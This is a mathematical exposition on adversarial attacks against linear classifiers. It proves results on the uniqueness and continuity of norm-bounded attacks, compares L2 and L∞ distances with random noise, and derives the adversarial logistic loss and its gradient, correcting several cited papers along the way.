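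Under L1, ties arise from equal weights rather than zero weights. For any u with ‖u‖₁ = 1,

w·u ≤ Σ|wᵢ||uᵢ| ≤ ‖w‖∞ Σ|uᵢ| = ‖w‖∞.

Equality holds only if every non-zero uᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and is on a coordinate where |wᵢ| is largest. If j coordinates tie for largest, the best perturbations therefore form a face of dimension j − 1. With w = (3, −3) and the same x, the score is 3 and the L1 distance to the boundary z₁ = z₂ is 1. The edge of the diamond around x from (1, 1) to (2, 2) lies on that boundary.

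If the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, either kind of tie has probability zero. The attack therefore lands on a corner of the cube for almost every w, even though the corners have no area. Points inside the edges and faces make up nearly all of the cube's surface, but they are contact points only for weights that produce a tie.

### When the attack is unique

A ball is strictly convex if its surface contains no straight segment. This property determines whether ties can happen:

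**The attack is unique for every non-zero w exactly when the ball is strictly convex.**

First suppose that the attack is not unique for some w, so that two different points u and u′ of norm 1 satisfy w·u = w·u′ = ‖w‖∗. Every point z on the segment between them also satisfies w·z = ‖w‖∗. Then ‖z‖ ≤ 1 by the triangle inequality, and ‖z‖ ≥ 1 because w·z ≤ ‖w‖∗‖z‖. The whole segment therefore lies on the surface, so the ball is not strictly convex.

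For the other direction, suppose that the surface contains a segment from u to u′, and let c be its midpoint. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, there is a hyperplane through c with the whole ball on one side. Let w be perpendicular to this hyperplane and point away from the ball. Then w·c is the largest value of w·z on the ball, which is ‖w‖∗. Neither w·u nor w·u′ can exceed ‖w‖∗, but their average is w·c = ‖w‖∗, so both must equal it, and u and u′ tie as maximizers for this w.

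For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the equality condition in Young's inequality leaves only one possible value for each uᵢ, so the attack is unique for every w and the Lp ball is strictly convex. With two or more inputs, the L1 and L∞ balls have flat sides and are not strictly convex. (With one input, every norm ball is an interval and the attack is always unique.)

Every contact point u is a subgradient of the dual norm at w, since ‖z‖∗ ≥ u·z = ‖w‖∗ + u·(z − w) for every z. The attack is therefore unique exactly when the dual norm is differentiable at w. For L∞ attacks, the dual norm is ‖w‖₁, which is differentiable except where some weight is zero, so ties occur exactly when some weight is zero.

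A ball can have corners without having flat sides. For example, two discs of radius 1 with centres at (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) overlap in a lens, which is the unit ball of a norm because it is convex and symmetric about the origin. Its sides are curved, so the attack is unique for every w. Each of its two tips is the contact point for a range of weight directions, as each corner of a square is. Strict convexity therefore makes the attack unique for each w, but many different w can still share the same attack.

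The theorem applies to the smallest perturbation and the fixed-budget attack. Chan lists a third formulation, which adds the two goals together and minimises

‖δ‖ + λ(m + y(w·δ))

for a chosen λ > 0. With a linear classifier, this formulation leaves the length of the attack undetermined in every norm. A perturbation of norm t in the best direction gives a total of λm + t(1 − λ‖w‖∗). If λ is less than 1/‖w‖∗, the best choice is t = 0, which is no attack. If λ is greater, the total falls without limit as t grows. At λ = 1/‖w‖∗, every length ties.

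### Comparing L2 and L∞ distances

The L2 distance from x to the boundary is m/‖w‖₂ and the L∞ distance is m/‖w‖₁. The first divided by the second is

‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂,

which depends only on the weights. Squaring ‖w‖₁ gives Σwᵢ² plus cross terms that are never negative, so the ratio is at least 1, with equality when only one weight is non-zero. For the upper bound, apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to w and sign(w):

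‖w‖₁ = w·sign(w) ≤ ‖w‖₂‖sign(w)‖₂ ≤ √d ‖w‖₂.

The ratio reaches √d when all the weights have the same non-zero absolute value. If n weights are equal in absolute value and the rest are zero, the ratio is √n. The square of the ratio can therefore serve as a rough count of how many weights matter.

The ratio also has a geometric meaning. Let θ be the angle between w and sign(w), which is also the angle between the L2 and L∞ attacks. If n weights are non-zero, sign(w) has length √n, and so

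‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ = √n cos θ.

| Weights | Non-zero weights | ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ | Angle between the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3), the running example | 2 | 1.4 | 8° |
| 784 equal weights | 784 | 28 | 0° |
| 784 Gaussian weights | 784 | about 22 | about 37° |
| One weight of 1 and 783 of 0.001 | 784 | 1.8 | 86° |
| One weight of 1 and 783 of zero | 1 | 1 | 0° |

In the Gaussian row, the weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so |wᵢ| averages √(2/π) and wᵢ² averages 1. In high dimensions, ‖w‖₁ is therefore close to d√(2/π) and ‖w‖₂ is close to √d, which makes the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ about √(2d/π), or 22.3 for d = 784. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves this limit for weight vectors whose direction is uniformly random, as it is for these Gaussian weights.

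In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) state a theorem with a different limit for the average ratio for a random hyperplane, √(2/π), or about 0.80. This is impossible because the ratio is never below 1. The proof sets the ratio equal to cos θ. It places x at (1, …, 1)/√d and treats the L∞ distance from x to the hyperplane as 1, when it is 1/√d. Restoring the missing factor of √d gives 22.3 again at d = 784.

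The error has little effect on Burfitt and colleagues' argument. They want to estimate how much decision boundary lies near the data using L∞ attacks, which take less computation than L2 attacks, and this requires the ratio of the two distances to be nearly constant. With the same correction, their bound on the variance of the ratio becomes π − 2, so the standard deviation is at most about 1.07, which is small compared with 22.3.

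Measured in L2, the L∞ attack is 1/cos θ times as long as the L2 attack. This ratio is about 1.25 for Gaussian weights. It is nearly 16 when one weight is 1 and the other 783 are 0.001, because the L∞ attack moves all 784 coordinates by the same amount, and 783 of them barely affect the score.

The last two rows of the table have similar ratios but very different L∞ attacks. Replacing the tiny weights with zeros turns the L∞ attack by about 88°, although the weights themselves hardly change. (Jumps of this kind are the subject of the next section.)

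### Random noise on the cube

The same ratio measures how much more an attacker changes the score than a random perturbation does. Suppose that δ is a random corner of the L∞ ball of radius ε, with each coordinate independently +ε or −ε with equal probability. The change in the score then has mean zero and variance Σε²wᵢ² = ε²‖w‖₂², so a typical change is about ε‖w‖₂. The attacker's corner changes the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is larger by a factor of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂.

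In the running example with ε = 0.5, the four corners change the score by 3.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −3.5. The root mean square of these changes is 2.5, which equals ε‖w‖₂, whereas the attacker always picks the corner that changes the score by −3.5.

In two dimensions, a random corner is the best one a quarter of the time. In high dimensions, chance almost never finds it. If ε equals the L∞ distance and no weight is zero, only one corner reaches the boundary, so a random corner succeeds with probability 2^−d. A larger budget helps less than one might expect. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, a random corner reaches the boundary with probability at most

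exp(−m² / (2ε²‖w‖₂²)).

For a ratio of 22.3 and a budget of twice the L∞ distance, the probability that a random corner succeeds is less than 1 in 10^27. The normal approximation to the sum suggests that a random corner needs a budget of about 9.6 times the L∞ distance to succeed 1% of the time.

Franceschi and colleagues study noise that is uniform inside the ball rather than confined to its corners. In the cube, each coordinate is then uniform between −ε and ε and has variance ε²/3, so a typical change in the score is smaller than for a random corner by a factor of √3. Their theorem covers every Lp norm. It compares the smallest perturbation with the amount by which one must scale up the noise before it changes the classifier's answer with some small fixed probability. The ratio of the two is of the order of

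d^(1/p) ‖w‖q / ‖w‖₂,

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The theorem bounds the ratio above and below by multiples of this expression, and the multiples depend on the chosen probability but not on x.

The expression comes from the typical size of one coordinate of the noise, which is about d^(−1/p) for a random point in the unit Lp ball. The noise therefore changes the score by about d^(−1/p)‖w‖₂, while the attack changes it by ‖w‖q. Under L∞, the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. Under L1, it is d‖w‖∞/‖w‖₂, which for random weights grows like √(2d ln d), or about 102 at d = 784. Random noise is least effective under L1 because it spreads the perturbation over many coordinates, while the attack puts all of it on the coordinate with the largest weight.

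High dimension alone does not guarantee a gap between random noise and the worst-case attack under L∞. Franceschi and colleagues point out that the problem is effectively one-dimensional if only the first weight is non-zero. A short calculation shows that noise drawn uniformly from the cube then has a 1% chance of success when the cube's L∞ radius is only 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times the L∞ distance to the decision boundary.

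### The √d gap under L2

Under L2, the gap is of order √d for every non-zero w. Franceschi and colleagues credit this case to two earlier papers. Suppose the noise is uniform on a sphere of radius η, and let r = m/‖w‖₂ be the L2 distance to the boundary. Rotating the coordinates does not change the distribution of the noise, so one can point the first axis straight at the boundary. The noise reaches the boundary when its first coordinate is at least r.

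The squares of the noise's d coordinates add up to η² and all have the same average, so that average is η²/d. The first coordinate is therefore typically about η/√d, and nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. For the first coordinate to reach r, the noise must typically have length about r√d.

The exact multiple depends on how often the noise has to succeed. In high dimensions, the first coordinate is close to a normal variable with standard deviation η/√d. Such a variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so a 1% success rate requires η ≈ r√d/2.33. For d = 784, this is 12 times the length of the attack. Bounds that hold in every dimension are also available. For any success probability ρ between 0 and 1/12, the required η/r lies between

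√d / √(2 ln(2/ρ)) and √d / √(1 − 12ρ).

For ρ = 0.01 and d = 784, the bounds are about 8.6 and 30.

The result holds regardless of the data or how the classifier learned its weights, provided that the classifier is linear, the noise has no preferred direction, inputs can move freely and ρ stays fixed as d grows. If the noise must never reach the boundary, its length has to stay below r, and the gap disappears. A gap of √d does not mean that the attack itself is small, since r depends on the score margin.

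Noise with a preferred direction can do better. Franceschi and colleagues also consider Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, which describes how strongly the noise varies in each direction and how its coordinates move together. They scale Σ so that the variances of the coordinates sum to 1. The change in the score then has standard deviation ‖√Σ w‖₂, where √Σ is the matrix whose square is Σ, and the gap is of the order of

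‖w‖₂ / ‖√Σ w‖₂.

If the noise is equally strong in every direction, Σ is the identity matrix divided by d, and the gap is again √d. If all the noise lies along w, the expression equals 1. A 1% success rate then requires a standard deviation of only r/2.33 along w, whatever the dimension.

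## Proofs about how the attack moves when the weights change

Sudden turns in the L∞ attack, such as the 88° turn when tiny weights are set to zero, come from changes in the weights. If the weights stay fixed and only the input moves, the attack changes continuously under any norm.

### Changing the input

The smallest perturbation is −y(m/‖w‖∗)u, where u is the perturbation of norm 1 that raises w·u the most. Since m = y(w·x + b) and y² = 1, the label drops out:

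δ = −(w·x + b) u / ‖w‖∗.

The vector u depends only on the weights, as long as the attacker breaks any ties the same way for every input. The perturbation is therefore an affine function of x, which means a linear function plus a constant. Moving the input from x to x′ changes δ by

−(w·(x′ − x)) u / ‖w‖∗,

and the generalised Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of this change to ‖x′ − x‖. In the running example, raising the first coordinate of x from 2 to 2.1 raises the score from 5 to 5.4 and the L∞ distance from 0.714 to 0.771. The direction of the attack is still (−1, 1).

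The fixed-budget attack, −yεu, is the same for every input with a given label. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) treats an attack as a function of the input and its label, and reaches the same result for logistic regression under L∞.

This result requires a loss that falls whenever the score margin rises. Haldar and Song also work out linear regression with squared error, where the worst attack pushes the prediction further from its target. The attack reverses direction when the prediction crosses the target, so it jumps as the input changes. The attack on a linear classifier with the squared loss (1 − m)² would also jump. In the running example this loss is 16, and an L∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can raise it to 56.25 by increasing the score margin from 5 to 8.5. That attack makes the classifier more confident in the right answer, so it cannot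 cause a misclassification. The rest of this section deals with attacks that lower the margin.

Upper and lower limits on the inputs also make the fixed-budget attack depend on x. Under L∞, coordinate i moves by the smaller of ε and rᵢ, its distance from the limit it is moving toward. This amount never changes by more than xᵢ does, so the limits don't make the attack jump as x changes.

### Changing the weights under L2

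In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021; journal version 2023), Kanai, Yamada and colleagues prove two lemmas about how the fixed-budget attack depends on the weights, one for L2 and one for L∞. They use the lemmas to study the training loss and state them for classifiers without a bias, but adding a bias would not change the fixed-budget attack.

Under L2 the attack is −yεw/‖w‖₂. Suppose the weights change by a small vector h, and split h into a part parallel to w and a part h⊥ perpendicular to it. The parallel part makes w longer or shorter without turning it, so the attack stays where it is. The perpendicular part turns w by an angle of about ‖h⊥‖₂/‖w‖₂. The attack turns by the same angle on a sphere of radius ε, so it moves by about

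ε‖h⊥‖₂ / ‖w‖₂.

The Jacobian, which is the matrix of partial derivatives of the attack with respect to the weights, expresses the same thing:

−(yε/‖w‖₂)(I − wwᵀ/‖w‖₂²).

The matrix in brackets removes the part of a vector parallel to w and keeps the rest. When the input has two or more dimensions, the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a vector is therefore ε/‖w‖₂.

For example, let ε = 0.5 and let the running example's weights change from (4, −3) to (4, −2.9). The change has length 0.1, and its component perpendicular to w has length 0.08. The attack's estimated movement is 0.5 × 0.08/5 = 0.008, and the exact formula gives 0.0081.

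Kanai and colleagues' lemma for L2 extends this local estimate to weights that are far apart. If ‖w‖₂ is at least w_min > 0 for both weight vectors, then

‖δ − δ′‖₂ ≤ (ε/w_min) ‖w − w′‖₂,

where δ and δ′ are the attacks for w and w′. In other words, the attack is Lipschitz continuous with constant ε/w_min. Their proof takes the largest stretch of the Jacobian over the region where ‖w‖₂ ≥ w_min and uses it as the Lipschitz constant. That step has a gap. A bound on derivatives limits the movement between two points only if some path of the right length joins them inside the region, and normally the path is a straight segment. Here the region is everything outside a ball, which isn't convex. The segment from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), for instance, passes through the origin, where the attack isn't even defined.

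The lemma is nevertheless true, and a different argument proves it. Let P(w) be the point nearest to w in the ball of radius w_min around the origin. For every w in the region, P(w) = w_min w/‖w‖₂, so the attack is just a rescaled projection:

δ = −yε P(w) / w_min.

Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart. To see why, write p = P(w) and p′ = P(w′). Since p is the nearest point of the ball to w, moving from p towards p′ can't bring it closer to w, and so (w − p)·(p′ − p) ≤ 0. In the same way, (w′ − p′)·(p − p′) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

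‖p − p′‖₂² ≤ (w − w′)·(p − p′) ≤ ‖w − w′‖₂ ‖p − p′‖₂,

and hence ‖p − p′‖₂ ≤ ‖w − w′‖₂. Multiplying by ε/w_min completes the proof. No smaller constant would work, because the two sides of the lemma are equal whenever both weight vectors have length exactly w_min.

The lower bound on ‖w‖₂ is also necessary, because the weights (s, 0) and (−s, 0) produce attacks that are 2ε apart, however small s is. In every norm, the attack depends only on the direction of w and reverses when w does, so it cannot be continuous at w = 0.

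### Sign changes under L∞

Under L∞ the attack is −yε sign(w). While the weights stay inside one orthant, their signs are fixed and the attack doesn't move. When a weight crosses zero, the attack moves 2ε in that coordinate, from one corner of the cube to an adjacent one.

In their lemma for L∞, Kanai and colleagues state that the attack is the same for two weight vectors if all their corresponding signs agree, and that it is not Lipschitz continuous where at least one sign differs. For example, the weights (1, s) and (1, −s) are 2s apart and their attacks are 2ε apart, so the distance between the attacks divided by the distance between the weights is ε/s, which grows without limit as s shrinks to 0.

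Sign differences rule out a Lipschitz constant only when weights can be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that every weight has an absolute value of at least c. Two weight vectors that differ in k signs are then at least 2c√k apart, and their attacks are exactly 2ε√k apart, so the attack is Lipschitz continuous on this set with constant ε/c.

The L2 and L∞ constants have the same form, but w_min is a lower bound on the length of the whole weight vector, while c is a lower bound on its smallest absolute entry. For 784 independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation 1, ‖w‖₂ is about 28 and the smallest absolute weight averages about 0.0016, which makes the L∞ constant about 17,500 times as large as the L2 constant. The L∞ constant also applies only to weights that step from one orthant to another, as they can in a training update. Weights that change continuously must pass through zero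 to reach another orthant, and the attack jumps at zero.

Kanai and colleagues bound the jump by 2ε because each attack stays within ε of the input. This bound holds in the L∞ norm, but their paper measures the jump by its Euclidean length, which is 2ε√k when k signs change and can be as large as 2ε√d. With d = 784, ε = 0.1 and 100 sign changes, an attack of length 2.8 moves by 2. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that the L∞ attack is discontinuous, since a single sign change causes a jump.

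The smallest perturbation jumps as well. Take w = (1, t) with b = 0, x = (2, 1) and y = +1. At t = 0.01, the smallest L∞ perturbation is about (−1.990, −1.990), and at t = −0.01 it is about (−1.970, 1.970). Its second coordinate changes by almost 4, even though the distance to the boundary changes by only 0.02.

The L1 attack puts the whole change on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so it jumps when another coordinate's absolute weight becomes the largest. If w changes from (1, 0.99) to (1, 1.01), the attack switches from the first coordinate to the second and moves by ε√2 in L2 distance.

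### Norms between L2 and L∞

For Lp norms with p between 2 and ∞, the attack's behaviour is between the L2 and L∞ cases. Let w = (1, t), and let the second weight change from t to −t. Only the second coordinate of the attack changes, by reversing sign, so the distance the attack moves is the same whichever norm we use to measure it. The table gives this distance for three values of t.

| Norm that limits δ | 1/(p − 1) | t = 0.01 | t = 0.0001 | t = 0.000001 |
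|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1 | 0.02ε | 0.0002ε | 0.000002ε |
| L4 | 1/3 | 0.43ε | 0.093ε | 0.02ε |
| L10 | 1/9 | 1.2ε | 0.72ε | 0.43ε |
| L100 | 1/99 | 1.91ε | 1.82ε | 1.74ε |
| L∞ | 0 | 2ε | 2ε | 2ε |

The numbers follow from the general formula for the attack, in which coordinate i changes in proportion to |wᵢ|^(q−1), where q − 1 = 1/(p − 1). The second coordinate of the attack is therefore about ε|t|^(1/(p−1)), and it moves by twice that much when t changes sign. For p = 4 and t = 0.01, it moves by 2ε × 0.01^(1/3), or about 0.43ε.

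The shape of the ball explains the exponent. Near the point (1, 0), the surface of the Lp ball is almost flat for large p. A point on the surface with second coordinate z has a first coordinate of (1 − |z|^p)^(1/p), which is close to 1 − |z|^p/p. On the L10 ball, going up to z = 0.6 lowers the first coordinate only from 1 to 0.9994, whereas on the circle it drops to 0.8. For a small positive t, the attacker wants the largest value of

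1 − z^p/p + tz,

and setting the derivative to zero gives z^(p−1) = t, or z = t^(1/(p−1)). Under L10 the attacker gives up so little in the first coordinate that even a weight of 0.01 justifies a large move in the second.

For any finite p > 1, the movement shrinks to zero as t does, so the attack is continuous. For p above 2, however, it shrinks more slowly than t, so the ratio of the attack's movement to the change in the weights has no upper limit, and the attack is not Lipschitz continuous. Under L10, for example, the weight that changes sign must be a billion times smaller for the attack to move a tenth as far.

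A weaker property still holds. A map is Hölder continuous with exponent α if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input raised to the power α. Lipschitz continuity is the case α = 1. For p ≥ 2, the Lp attack is Hölder continuous with α = 1/(p − 1), and the proof works one coordinate at a time. For any two numbers a and b,

|sign(a)|a|^α − sign(b)|b|^α| ≤ 2^(1−α) |a − b|^α.

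If a and b have the same sign, the inequality holds even without the factor 2^(1−α), because z^α rises fastest near zero. If they have opposite signs, the left-hand side is |a|^α + |b|^α and |a − b| equals |a| + |b|. Since z^α is concave, the average of its values at |a| and |b| is at most its value at their midpoint, which gives the inequality.

Now take two weight vectors with ‖w‖q = ‖w′‖q = 1, so that uᵢ = sign(wᵢ)|wᵢ|^α. Apply the inequality to each coordinate, raise both sides to the power p and add them up. Since pα = q, the result is

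‖u − u′‖p ≤ 2^(1−α) ‖w − w′‖q^α.

For weights of other sizes, suppose that ‖w‖q and ‖w′‖q are both at least c. Rescaling them to norm 1 multiplies the distance between them by at most 2/c, as one can check with the triangle inequality. The attacks with budget ε therefore satisfy

‖δ − δ′‖p ≤ 2ε (‖w − w′‖q / c)^(1/(p−1)).

Mathematicians call the map from w to u the Mazur map. Stanisław Mazur introduced it in 1929 to show that the points of the unit spheres of different Lp spaces can be matched one to one by maps that are uniformly continuous in both directions. *Quantitative nonlinear embeddings into Lebesgue sequence spaces* (2012) also derives estimates for the map from inequalities about single coordinates, but does not work out the best constants. In *Hölder estimates for the noncommutative Mazur maps* (2014), Ricard calls the Hölder exponents an easy exercise for ordinary Lp spaces and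 proves that the same exponents hold when operators replace functions.

Cheng, He and Xiang (2026), in *Sphere version of Banach–Kadec–Paley theorem*, prove that neither the exponent α nor the factor 2^(1−α) can be improved, even with only two coordinates. For the exponent, they let one coordinate shrink to zero, much as t does in the table. For the factor, they reverse the sign of one of two equal coordinates. Changing any single weight from t to −t attains the bound, since both sides then equal 2|t|^α, so no other change of the same size in the dual norm moves the attack further.

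As p grows, α falls to 0 and 2^(1−α) rises to 2. So the bound on how far the attack moves approaches 2ε, the size of the L∞ jump, whatever the distance between the two weight vectors.

For p between 1 and 2, the exponent 1/(p − 1) is at least 1, so small weights cause no difficulty. By the estimates in Cheng and colleagues' paper, the map from weights to attack is Lipschitz continuous with constant 1/(p − 1) on weights with dual norm 1. To show that no smaller constant works, they use an example in which two nearly equal coordinates swap values. The constant is 2 for L1.5 and 100 for L1.01, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Under L1, the attack jumps at this kind of swap.

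### The cost of an outdated attack

Even where the attack jumps, the damage it does is continuous. The fixed-budget attack lowers the score margin by ε‖w‖∗, and the triangle inequality gives

|‖w‖∗ − ‖w′‖∗| ≤ ‖w − w′‖∗.

The score margin left after the attack is therefore also continuous in the weights. For w = (1, t), the L∞ attack reduces the margin by ε(1 + |t|). This reduction is 1.01ε at both t = 0.01 and t = −0.01, and it varies continuously between them. It is not differentiable at t = 0, which matters for the training loss.

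Suppose an attacker computes the L∞ attack at t = 0.01 and keeps using it after t changes to −0.01. The old attack now moves the second coordinate in the wrong direction, so it lowers the margin by 0.99ε, while the best attack would lower it by 1.01ε. The difference is 2ε|t|. If several signs are out of date, each adds 2ε|wᵢ| to the difference. This amount is small right after a weight changes sign because the weight is still small.

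A similar bound holds in every norm. If u is the best direction for w, then after the weights change to w′,

w′·u = w·u + (w′ − w)·u ≥ ‖w‖∗ − ‖w′ − w‖∗ ≥ ‖w′‖∗ − 2‖w′ − w‖∗.

The old attack therefore loses at most 2ε‖w′ − w‖∗ compared with the best one.

The loss is much smaller under L2. If the weights turn by an angle φ, the old attack lowers the margin by ε‖w′‖₂ cos φ, so the loss is ε‖w′‖₂(1 − cos φ), or about ε‖w′‖₂φ²/2 for small angles. In the example, φ is about 0.02, so the loss is 0.0002ε, compared with 0.02ε under L∞. Halving t would divide the L2 loss by four and the L∞ loss by two.

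### When the attack must jump

A general result from optimisation theory, Claude Berge's maximum theorem of 1959, covers both the continuous damage and the jumping attack. Suppose that f(δ, w) is continuous in δ and w together, and that for each w one maximises f over a non-empty, closed and bounded set of δ that varies continuously with w. Then:

- The maximum value is a continuous function of w.
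- The set of maximisers is upper hemicontinuous. If wₙ converges to w, and maximisers δₙ for wₙ converge to some δ, then δ is a maximiser for w.

For the fixed-budget attack, f is −y(w·δ) and the permitted set is the ball of radius ε, which doesn't depend on the weights. Upper hemicontinuity is easy to verify directly. If wₙ → w, uₙ → u, and wₙ·uₙ = ‖wₙ‖∗ for every n, then letting n go to infinity gives w·u = ‖w‖∗.

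The theorem allows the set of best attacks to grow suddenly at a particular w. For w = (1, t) under L∞, the best direction u is the corner (1, 1) when t is positive and (1, −1) when t is negative. At t = 0, every point on the edge between these corners is a best direction. The edge contains both corners, as the theorem requires, but it also contains points such as (1, 0) that are not close to the best direction for any small nonzero t.

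If the best attack is unique for every non-zero w, it is also continuous there. The attacks all lie in a bounded set, so if the attacks for wₙ did not converge to the attack for w as wₙ converges to w, some subsequence of them would converge to a different point. By upper hemicontinuity, that point would also be a best attack for w, which contradicts uniqueness. When the ball is strictly convex, the best attack is unique for every non-zero w, so this proves continuity for L4, L10 and L100 without using their formulas.

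The converse is also true: if the ball has a flat side, the attack must jump somewhere. Let u and u′ be two different directions that tie for some w, and let h = u − u′. Nudge the weights to w + sh for a small s > 0, and let u₊ be a best direction there. Then

(w + sh)·u₊ ≥ (w + sh)·u and w·u ≥ w·u₊.

Adding these inequalities and dividing by s gives h·u₊ ≥ h·u. The same argument for weights w − sh, with best direction u₋, gives h·u₋ ≤ h·u′. Subtracting, one finds

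h·(u₊ − u₋) ≥ h·(u − u′) = ‖u − u′‖₂²,

so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality ‖u₊ − u₋‖₂ ≥ ‖u − u′‖₂. This holds however small s is. The attack therefore jumps by at least ε‖u − u′‖₂ as the weights pass through w.

No rule for breaking ties can remove this jump, because u₊ and u₋ belong to weights on either side of the tie. Under L∞, setting sign(0) to 0, 1 or anything in between only changes the attack at t = 0. With the usual convention sign(0) = 0, the attack jumps twice by ε instead of once by 2ε.

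The L∞ attack jumps because the square has a flat side between two corners. Kanai and colleagues attribute the jump to the attack's position at a corner, but corners explain only why the attack stays still while the weights change. The lens-shaped ball from the section on geometry shows the difference because it has tips but no flat sides. While w is within 30 degrees of the vertical, the attack stays at a tip. As w turns further, the attack slides away from the tip along the curved side, without a jump.

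Berge's theorem also applies to nonlinear classifiers. If a neural network's loss is continuous in its inputs and weights, then its worst-case loss over the ball is continuous in the weights, whichever norm defines the ball. The attack itself can still jump, even under L2, because strict convexity of the ball no longer guarantees that the attack is unique. Kanai and colleagues point out that the loss may have several local maxima around an input, and that the attack can switch from one to another during training.

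### Continuous attacks that are almost the best

An attacker who accepts slightly less damage can avoid the L∞ jump. Replace each sign(wᵢ) by tanh(wᵢ/τ), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and τ > 0 is a number of the attacker's choice:

δᵢ = −yε tanh(wᵢ/τ).

Every coordinate stays within the budget because tanh is between −1 and 1. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so the attack is Lipschitz continuous with constant ε/τ for all weights, including zero.

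The best attack lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ| through coordinate i. The smooth attack falls short of this by

ε|wᵢ|(1 − tanh(|wᵢ|/τ)) = τε · z(1 − tanh z), where z = |wᵢ|/τ.

Since 1 − tanh z = 2/(e^(2z) + 1), the last factor equals v/(e^v + 1) with v = 2z. Its derivative is zero when e^v(v − 1) = 1, at v ≈ 1.278, where the factor equals v − 1 ≈ 0.278. The smooth attack therefore loses at most about 0.28τε per coordinate. It loses nothing on a zero weight and almost nothing on weights much larger than τ.

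In the example with w = (1, t) and τ = 0.1, changing t from 0.01 to −0.01 moves the smooth attack by 0.2ε, while the best attack moves by 2ε. The smooth attack lowers the score margin by 1.001ε, which is less than 1% below the best attack's 1.01ε. A smaller τ would reduce the worst-case shortfall but make the attack move faster as the weights change. With τ = 0.01, the same change in t moves the smooth attack by 1.52ε.

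The total loss over the coordinates is at most 0.28τεd. This bound is loose for most weight vectors because the loss reaches it only when every weight is about 0.64τ in absolute value. For 784 Gaussian weights with standard deviation 1 and τ = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of about 3.5% of the damage, but the expected loss is about 0.4%.

Other functions can replace tanh. One choice is wᵢ/τ, cut off at −1 and 1. It has the same maximum slope, 1/τ, and it loses at most 0.25τε per coordinate, with the worst case at |wᵢ| = τ/2. No function g with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1/τ can improve on that figure. Between −τ/2 and τ/2, such a function can rise by at most 1. Its losses at these two weights add up to

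(τε/2)(2 − g(τ/2) + g(−τ/2)) ≥ τε/2,

so at least one of them is τε/4 or more. The cut-off function has kinks at wᵢ = ±τ, whereas tanh is smooth everywhere.

The cut-off attack is also the exact solution to a slightly different problem. It comes from maximising

w·u − (τ/2)‖u‖₂²

over the cube and then setting δ = −yεu. The second term penalises long perturbations, and it makes the maximiser unique even when some weights are zero. By Berge's theorem, the solution is then continuous in the weights, although the cube still has flat sides.

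## Proofs about the loss used in adversarial training

Adversarial training chooses weights and a bias that minimize the adversarial loss. For a linear classifier, the closed form of the attack also gives a closed form of this loss. The slope of the loss depends on the point the attack produces, so it jumps when the L∞ attack switches from one corner of the cube to another.

### The adversarial logistic loss

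Logistic regression, a standard method for training linear classifiers, uses the loss

log(1 + exp(−m)).

This equals log 2, or about 0.69, when the score margin is zero, and it falls towards zero as the margin grows. The worst attack within the budget leaves a margin of m − ε‖w‖∗, so the adversarial loss for one example is

log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖∗)).

Here ‖w‖∗ is ‖w‖₁ for L∞ attacks and ‖w‖₂ for L2 attacks. In the running example, an attack with a budget of 0.5 raises the loss from 0.007 to 0.079 under L2 and to 0.201 under L∞. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same substitution for any smooth convex loss that never increases as the margin grows. The adversarial loss for a training set is the average over all n examples.

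The adversarial logistic loss is convex in the weights and bias, so every local minimum is global. It is convex because −m is linear in w and b, ‖w‖∗ is convex, and log(1 + e^z) is convex and increases with z. The loss is also continuous because the score margin left after the attack is continuous in the weights and bias.

The loss is continuous at w = 0 under L2 and wherever a weight is zero under L∞, but its gradient is not. When describing their plots, Kanai and colleagues mistakenly write that the loss itself is "not continuous" at these points, although an inequality they quote earlier in the paper implies that it is continuous.

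### Why the gradient follows the attack

Let

σ = 1 / (1 + exp(m − ε‖w‖∗)),

which is the probability that logistic regression assigns to the wrong label after the attack. Where the dual norm is differentiable, its gradient is the attack direction u, and the chain rule gives the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights:

σ(−yx + εu) = −σy(x + δ), where δ = −yεu.

This is the gradient of the ordinary logistic regression loss at the attacked input x + δ. A training program can therefore compute δ, hold it constant, and differentiate as if x + δ were ordinary data.

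By Danskin's theorem, the gradient has no extra term for the way δ changes with the weights. Suppose F(w) is the maximum of f(w, δ) over a closed and bounded set of δ, and f and its gradient in w are continuous. If a single δ gives the maximum, F is differentiable at w, and its gradient is that of f with δ held fixed. If several δ tie and f is convex in w, the subgradients of F are all the weighted averages of the gradients of f at the tied δ. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) uses a version for L2 attacks in which a single number between −1 and 1 describes the perturbation.

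For convex f, half of the proof takes one line. Let δ be a best attack at w, and let g be the gradient of f there with δ held fixed. For any other weights w′,

F(w′) ≥ f(w′, δ) ≥ f(w, δ) + g·(w′ − w) = F(w) + g·(w′ − w).

The first inequality holds because the attacker can still use δ after the weights change, and the second because f is convex. So g is a subgradient of F.

For a linear classifier, all attacks tied for best leave the same score margin, and hence the same σ, and they form a convex set. The subgradients are therefore exactly the vectors −σy(x + δ) where δ is a best attack. At w = 0, no perturbation affects the score, so every δ within the budget is a best attack and the subgradients fill a ball.

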